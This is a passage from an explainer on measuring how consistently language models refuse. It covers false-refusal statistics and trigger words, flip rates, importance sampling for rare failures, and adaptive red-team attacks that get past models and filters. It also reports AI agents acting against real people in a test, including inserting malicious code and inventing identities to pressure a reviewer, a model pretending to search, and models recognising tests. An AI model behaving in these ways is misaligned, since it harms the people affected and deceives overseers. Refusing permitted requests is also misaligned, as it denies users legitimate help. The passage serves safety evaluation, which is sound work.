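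A simpler test of consistency needs only the outcome labels. The tester keeps the paraphrases of each seed together and counts how many of them the model refused. For every refused paraphrase, the tester then calculates the share of the others in its group that the model answered, and averages the results:

contradiction share = average over refused paraphrases of (answered paraphrases in the rest of the group) / (size of the rest of the group)

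Suppose two invented models each refuse 25 of 500 harmless prompts, which form 100 groups of five:

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| False refusal rate | 5% | 5% |
| Groups with mixed outcomes | 25 | 0 |
| Groups refused throughout | 0 | 5 |
| Contradiction share | 100% | 0% |

Model E refuses one phrasing in each of 25 groups, so a user can usually rephrase and get an answer, while Model F refuses five subjects however the user phrases the request. Anonto and colleagues set out to separate these two patterns, and this measure does so without weights, a cutoff or access to the model's internals. ParaGuard records the seed of each paraphrase, so the same calculation would work on its data. The result would show whether Mistral is really less consistent across paraphrases than Qwen, but the paper doesn't report it.

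The calculation still depends on the paraphrases, because a similarity of 0.60 is a loose requirement and some mixed groups will reflect a real change in the request. Testers can check for this by grading the paraphrases by how much they change. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) generates three levels: the lowest keeps every original entity, event and action, the middle may drop one of them, and the highest may drop any number. Contradictions at the lowest level are the strongest evidence of inconsistency. As with harmful requests, testers also need a baseline from repeated runs of the unchanged prompts.

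### Words that trigger refusals

False refusals often depend on single words. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured this on eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Unlike Anonto and colleagues, they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0.

To find the words, they appended 24 harm-related words and 24 neutral ones to 96 prompts and recorded each model's internal state just before it began to answer. The average difference between the two sets of states gave a direction associated with refusal. They then appended each of 71,583 words to harmless prompts that Qwen 3.5 4B tended to refuse, and recorded how far each word moved the model's state along that direction. They made separate tables for the other seven models, each based on eight prompts. Sexual terms, slurs and words for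 violent crimes moved the state furthest towards refusal.

In one test, the researchers appended ten of the strongest trigger words, one at a time, to 20 harmless prompts that Qwen 3.5 4B almost never refused. The trigger words raised the refusal rate by an average of 37 percentage points compared with neutral words of similar length. In nearly all the refused runs, the model answered as if the added word were part of the request, so it had read the prompt as asking for something else rather than simply reacting to a stray word.

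Replacing a word gives a better picture of ordinary use. For about 250 hard OR-Bench prompts per model, the researchers replaced the strongest trigger word with a milder synonym. As a control, they replaced a word that had little effect on the model's internal state. The refusal rates below follow from their published results for four of the models:

| Model | Original prompt | Control word replaced | Trigger word replaced |
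|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 90% | 85% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 88% | 86% | 62% |
| Phi-4-mini | 48% | 45% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% | 12% | 8% |

Most of the effect came from removing the trigger word. Replacing it with a random synonym lowered refusals by 4 to 24 points across the eight models, and choosing the synonym ranked mildest in the table lowered them by another 2 to 8.

The main doubt is whether replacing the trigger word changed the request. Zhang and colleagues gave the pairs to two models that had not helped write them. GPT-6 Luna rated only 33% of these replacements as keeping the request the same, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rated 53% that way. Both accepted more than 80% of the control replacements. On the pairs that both models accepted, replacing the trigger word still lowered refusals by 5 to 20 points, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 29 points on all pairs.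 The effect seems real but smaller than the headline figures, though no person has checked the pairs.

The vocabulary of the harmless prompts partly determines the false refusal rate. Almost any model will look well calibrated on prompts without trigger words and overcautious on prompts full of them. If all five paraphrases of a question keep the same trigger word, the model may refuse them all and appear consistent. Testers can write some paraphrases with the word and some without it, and report the results separately.

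### Reporting both sides

Published results rarely allow a full comparison of harmful and harmless requests, even for a well-studied model. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen reported both a refusal rate and a flip rate (the share of prompts whose label changed), but only for harmful requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports a 10% refusal rate for the same model on harmless prompts, but no flip rate. The two studies also used different prompts and judges.

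A tester can avoid these gaps by running both sets with the same settings, judge and number of runs per prompt. The refusal rate covers all runs. The flip rate covers harmful prompts that the model refused at first, and harmless prompts that it answered at first. The results for four invented models, each tested on 100 prompts of each kind, might look like this:

| Model | Refusal rate, harmful | Flip rate, harmful | Refusal rate, harmless | Flip rate, harmless |
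|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 100% | 0% | 100% | No prompts to test |
| H | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| I | 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| J | 95% | 0% | 20% | 12.5% |

Model G refuses everything, so it has no answered harmless prompts from which to calculate a flip rate. Model H always fails on the same five prompts of each kind, while Model I has a 5% chance of failing on any prompt. Model J has the same results as Model H on harmful prompts, but it refuses each of 40 harmless prompts half the time. On the first run, it answers 80 harmless prompts on average, 20 of them from the unstable group, so a second run of the 80 would produce about ten false refusals.

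## What instability says about residual risk

Even with refusal and flip rates for both harmful and harmless prompts, a tester still doesn't know how much harm a model will do once people are using it. Heverin argues that instability measures help, and recommends flip rates and entropy to red teams, the groups that test a system by attacking it, as a way to get "a more realistic assessment of residual risk without assuming adversarial optimization". A tester would learn about the remaining risk from ordinary rewordings, without imitating an attacker who keeps refining a request. Heverin doesn't claim any general thresholds or guarantees.

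Testing many rewordings gives a better estimate than running one wording once. But the paper's stronger conclusion, that single-prompt tests systematically overestimate safety, partly follows from its design. Every base prompt had to pass a single-prompt test to enter the study, so the starting score was 100% and later runs could only lower it.

### Three factors in expected harm

Safety engineers treat risk as the likelihood of an event combined with its severity. For one type of harmful request, the harm to expect over a given period is:

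expected harm = (number of requests) × (chance of a harmful answer) × (average harm per harmful answer)

The total is the sum over all types. A flip rate is relevant only to the middle factor, and only for the rewordings tested. It also leaves out requests that the model answers straight away, since only a refused prompt can flip.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a month for threatening notes and 1,000 for working malware. The model gives a harmful answer to 20% of the requests for notes and 0.5% of the requests for malware, and a piece of working malware does 100 times as much harm as a note. If each note does one unit of harm, the notes do 200 units a month and the malware does 500, so a developer who started with the request type that flips most would be working on the smaller source of harm.

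Few safety tests cover more than the middle factor. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

Yu and colleagues account for the first factor by multiplying, for each subject, the share of test prompts that a model fails to refuse by the subject's share of real queries. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, and takes the shares of real queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The paper's results for violence and sexual content don't match its formula and put the two in the wrong order, so the last column here is recalculated from the paper's inputs.

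| Subject | Refusal rate in the test | Queries on the subject, per million | Expected answers, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | about 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | about 9,010 |

The model refused sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, yet it would answer about six times as many sexual requests. The failure rates for self-harm and sexual content differ by a factor of seven, but the expected numbers of answers differ by a factor of about 800.

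These numbers are rough because the calculation assumes that real users' requests are as objectionable as the test prompts and that the model refuses them equally often. Many real conversations on these subjects are probably milder. The calculation also doesn't account for severity, and eleven answers that encourage self-harm could easily do more damage than 9,000 sexual stories.

### Whose wordings the test covers

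The flip rate depends on how many rewordings of each kind the tester includes. Suppose role framing makes a model flip in 10% of runs, and each of four other kinds of rewording does so in 1%. With equal numbers of each kind, the flip rate is 2.8%. If real users choose role framing for only 1% of such requests and use the other four kinds for the rest, the rate in use is 1.1%. If a role-play prompt spreads online and half of all such requests copy it, the rate is 5.5%, although the model hasn't changed. If testers publish a separate rate for each kind, readers can apply their own weights.

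A developer can avoid guessing the mix by replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI samples ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the unreleased model write the next answer. The share of bad answers forecasts the rate after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026.

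Outside testers don't have these logs, but Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 WildChat conversations per model. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. That is respectable given that the WildChat conversations were about two years old, but they also came from ChatGPT and may be a worse guide to other companies' products.

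Real use also changes over time. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate in real use varied more over a single model's lifetime than between successive models. Some of this may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions. Even so, a flip rate measured before release reflects a mix of requests that may later change.

Replaying conversations also makes the model less likely to notice the test. When asked whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, GPT-5.2 classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The conventional tests covered coding, mathematics and scheming, so the result doesn't apply directly to refusals. But a bare list of harmful requests may be just as easy to recognise, and a model that recognises a test may refuse more often than it would in real use.

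### When someone searches for a failure

Testing a fixed set of rewordings can reveal a bad wording but can't rule out a worse one. If the worst of 25 rewordings gets a harmful answer 10% of the time, the worst possible wording does so at least that often, and perhaps every time. The malware requests in Heverin's study never flipped, but an untested wording could still flip them.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested two models that Anthropic has since replaced. The strongest attacks that adapt to the model's answers succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts, depending on the model, while a set of fixed templates almost never worked on either one. A tester who ran only the fixed templates would have reported almost no failures. These rates are per attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying on one request could succeed more often.

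Someone planning serious harm has more reason than someone who is merely curious to keep rewording a request until the model answers. Testing a fixed set of rewordings therefore probably understates the chance of a harmful answer most for the requests that could do the most harm.

### What the answer is worth, and what filters stop

A label of full compliance means the model gave the user what they asked for, or appeared to. It doesn't show whether the code runs, the instructions are correct, or the user could have found the same thing with a search engine. Neither entropy nor the flip rate measures severity.

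In Heverin's study, refusals flipped most often for ransomware text, where a harmful answer probably helps an attacker least, and never for malware code. Working malware would help an attacker much more than a ransom note, which most criminals could write themselves, although a model might write it more fluently in a foreign language.

Some judges score how useful an answer would be to someone with bad intentions, which is closer to what we need to estimate risk. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) compared these scores with refusal rates under many attacks. The two were mostly correlated, but for some kinds of attack the answers were much less useful than the refusal rate suggested, probably because the attack also damaged their quality. The paper warns that more capable models may lose less quality under these attacks, so an attack that produces harmless answers today may produce harmful ones later.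 A usefulness score is still only a judge's impression, so an expert has to check a sample of the answers on dangerous technical subjects.

Whether a harmful answer reaches the user also depends on filters and monitoring outside the model. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests and a filter independently stops 99% of those answers, one request in 100,000 results in a harmful answer reaching the user. But the model and the filter may fail on the same wordings. If the filter stops only half of the harmful answers, the rate rises to one request in 2,000. A tester who measures the model and the filter separately can multiply the two failure rates only if the failures are independent. It is safer to send the same reworded prompts through the complete system and record whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer.

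Monitoring works over a longer period. A provider that closes accounts after repeated harmful requests limits how many attempts a user can make, which matters most for harmful prompts that the model rarely answers. Tests of isolated runs don't measure this effect.

### Failures too rare to sample

At a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a million requests would produce about 100 harmful answers. By the rule for zero flips, ruling out a probability that high through ordinary sampling takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Doing this for all 65 of GPT-4o's base prompts in Heverin's study would take almost two million runs.

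Small models often have failures this rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without rewording, 10,000 times to each of five open models at temperature 1. They compared the results with a single answer at temperature 0.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one run | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 runs |
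|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking also depended on the number of runs. Llama 3.1 had fewer failing requests than Qwen until about 1,000 runs per request, and more after that. A small trained model judged the responses, and with 10,000 runs per request, even very rare labelling errors could account for some of these failures.

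#### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues estimate these small probabilities without thousands of runs by using importance sampling, which statisticians have long used for rare events. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers far more often, then correct for the alteration.

Suppose the original model writes one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 runs, and the altered version writes it in half of its runs. In 500 runs of the altered version, about 250 contain that answer. Each counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure, because the altered version is 5,000 times as likely to write it. Together they add up to about 0.05 failures, and dividing by the 500 runs gives about 0.0001, the original model's probability. In 500 runs of the original model, the tester would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

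In practice, harmful answers come in many versions, and each has its own weight. The general formula for k runs is:

estimated failure probability = (1/k) × Σ hᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the answer from run i, and hᵢ is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model generates that answer with probability p(xᵢ), and the altered version with probability q(xᵢ).

The formula gives the right result on average only if the altered version can write every harmful answer that the original could. The altered version should also write the original's most likely harmful answers fairly often. If it rarely produces one of them, most sets of 500 runs will miss that answer and give an estimate that is too low, while the sets that include it will give it a huge weight. The tester also needs the exact probability of each answer under both models. That requires access to the model's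 files, so outside testers can't use the method on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude. Even with that access, the result is only the probability that the judge will call an answer harmful.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against the 10,000 ordinary runs of each request. They report a close match with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, including for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 estimated from 500 runs. The comparison is weakest at those low probabilities. One harmful answer in 10,000 runs is compatible with a true probability anywhere between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800, so the ordinary runs can't show whether an individual estimate is accurate. The check also left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 runs. Some of the published estimates are below one in a billion, which the study can't confirm.

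#### What the rewordings did

The same study provides some of the best support for Heverin's general point. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the refusals, and estimated the failure probability of each paraphrase. Paraphrasing often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst paraphrase. Testing only the original wording would almost certainly have missed this risk.

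A test with one run per rewording could easily have missed that paraphrase too. If it fails 19% of the time and the other 24 almost never do, about 81% of such tests will show no flips and an entropy of zero for the request. The average failure probability over the 25 wordings is about 0.8%, and nearly all of it comes from that one paraphrase.

Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to forecast the worst failure among new prompts. If F is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is:

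1 − Fⁿ

If 99.9% of prompts have a failure probability of 1% or less, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 prompts exceeds 1%. This calculation holds only if the new prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. To check the forecasts, the researchers randomly put 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases in a test set and treated the rest as future prompts. Each request had 25 paraphrases, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The forecasts were accurate, but the test covered only more paraphrases of the same requests by the same writer, while real users would bring new subjects and new ways of asking.

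#### Estimating rare behaviour in closed models

A tester who can only send prompts and read answers needs a different method. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. The tester starts with randomly generated prompts, keeps the 10% that gave the most extreme answers, generates similar prompts from those, and repeats. Each stage covers an event one-tenth as likely as the last, so three stages reach events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

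They measured extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power, rather than refusals. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a medium reasoning setting, they estimated from 3,700 runs that the chance of an answer of at least 6,000 tokens was about 1 in 4,300. The same number of independent random prompts would have produced about one such answer. The method needs a score that rises gradually, such as length, to identify which prompts are getting closer to the event. A label of refusal or compliance doesn't show how close a prompt is, so a refusal test would need a graded score of how much help each answer gives.

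The results also show that a failure probability means little unless the source of the prompts is stated. When a different small model generated the random prompts, some estimates for the same tested model changed by up to a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. They compared the method with ordinary sampling in only four cases, and don't claim it is accurate for much rarer events.

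The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. By the fourth stage it blocked only about 30%, because the method had moved towards prompts that got past the filter. The estimate therefore reflects both the model and the filter.

### Harm without a request to refuse

Refusal measures begin with a harmful request, but a model that uses tools can also do harm while working on a legitimate task. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented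 identities to pressure the code's reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and some task instructions wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution. These conditions were unusual, so the count does not indicate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. But the agents had no harmful request to refuse, so a model could behave this way even if its flip rate were zero on every harmful prompt.

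Repeated runs are useful here too, even though flip rates aren't. More than nine in ten runs contained no unrequested action, so a tester who ran the challenge once would probably have seen nothing wrong. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Testers therefore need to isolate runs from one another before treating the share of bad runs as a probability.

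### What the measures are good for

Instability is more useful for finding failures than for estimating total harm. A developer can use flips to decide which prompts to work on and, as Broadwater and Broadwater found, where to look for hidden failures, without knowing how often real users send such requests.

The measures also suit regression checks, in which a developer runs the same test on each new version to see whether anything has become worse. Many of the gaps in the risk estimate matter less here, because an unrealistic mix of rewordings or a lenient judge affects both versions. The difference between their flip rates can still be informative when neither rate is a good estimate of failures in use. A prompt that flipped in none of 25 runs on the old version and in eight on the new one deserves attention, however rare it is in real traffic.

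Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, defend this limited use for a related test. One model plays a user talking to the model under test, and another grades the severity of any failure, which gives a score from 0 to 100. They accept the score for comparing models under a fixed set-up, but not for certifying that a model is safe. Using eight Norwegian scenarios, they compared several Qwen models with versions whose refusals had been disabled. Depending on the set-up, a randomly chosen run of the original model had an 89% to 100% chance of scoring higher than a run of the modified version. The test clearly responds to refusal behaviour, although two ordinary releases would differ much less.

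Gautam and colleagues also report that scores settle to within about one point after ten runs, but their calculation can't show this. For the intact models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and the average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9. Leaving out one run of ten always moves the average by one-ninth of the distance between that run and the ten-run average, so the nine-run difference had to be 8.3 / 9 = 0.9, however erratic the scores were. The spread of the single runs suggests that a ten-run average is typically almost three points from its long-run value, and that the difference between two versions is typically off by about four. Ten runs would be enough to detect a fall of 15 points, but a fall of five could easily be chance.

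A regression check loses its value if developers train on the prompts in it. The flip rate on those prompts would fall, but the model's decisions on other requests of the same type might flip as often as before. Developers can guard against this by keeping some base prompts and their rewordings away from the people who train the model.

### Does instability predict failures elsewhere?

No published study seems to test whether a model's flip rate or entropy predicts its failures under stronger attacks or after release. Heverin's claim about residual risk is therefore a reasonable hypothesis without direct evidence for or against it.

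The closest evidence concerns ordinary failure rates on fixed prompts, and it is discouraging. OpenAI's system cards report how new models respond to real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues tested whether these results predicted which kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common after a release. For kinds whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the system card results predicted the direction 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Replayed conversations predicted it 92% of the time on the same cases. There were probably few cases, since the percentages would fit 7 and 12 correct predictions out of 13.

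One reason for the poor result may be how OpenAI selected the prompts. If an earlier model failed on them partly by chance, its successor will tend to look better on them even if nothing has changed. Heverin chose base prompts because a model had refused them once, which has the opposite effect. A new version would look worse because the old one starts with a clean record on those prompts. Flip rates on unselected prompts with many rewordings might predict live failures better than OpenAI's difficult prompts did, but they might also do worse, because testers invent the rewordings, while OpenAI's prompts came from real users.

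Replaying real conversations forecast GPT-5.4's rate of misbehaviour better than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories of disallowed content. But it beat the assumption that nothing would change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the study, and was no more accurate overall. Its largest error was a factor of 21, for the model's habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. OpenAI ran the study with its own graders and private data, so outsiders can't easily check it.

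A developer could test Heverin's hypothesis with data it already collects. It would measure flip rates and entropy for a few hundred base prompts using fixed rewordings. A separate team would then attack the same requests adaptively, to see whether the model complied sooner with those whose refusals had been unstable. Over several releases, the developer could also check whether changes in the flip rate matched changes in failures in deployment. The comparison should include the plain failure rate from the same runs, because entropy is worth using as a risk measure only if it predicts something that the failure rate doesn't.
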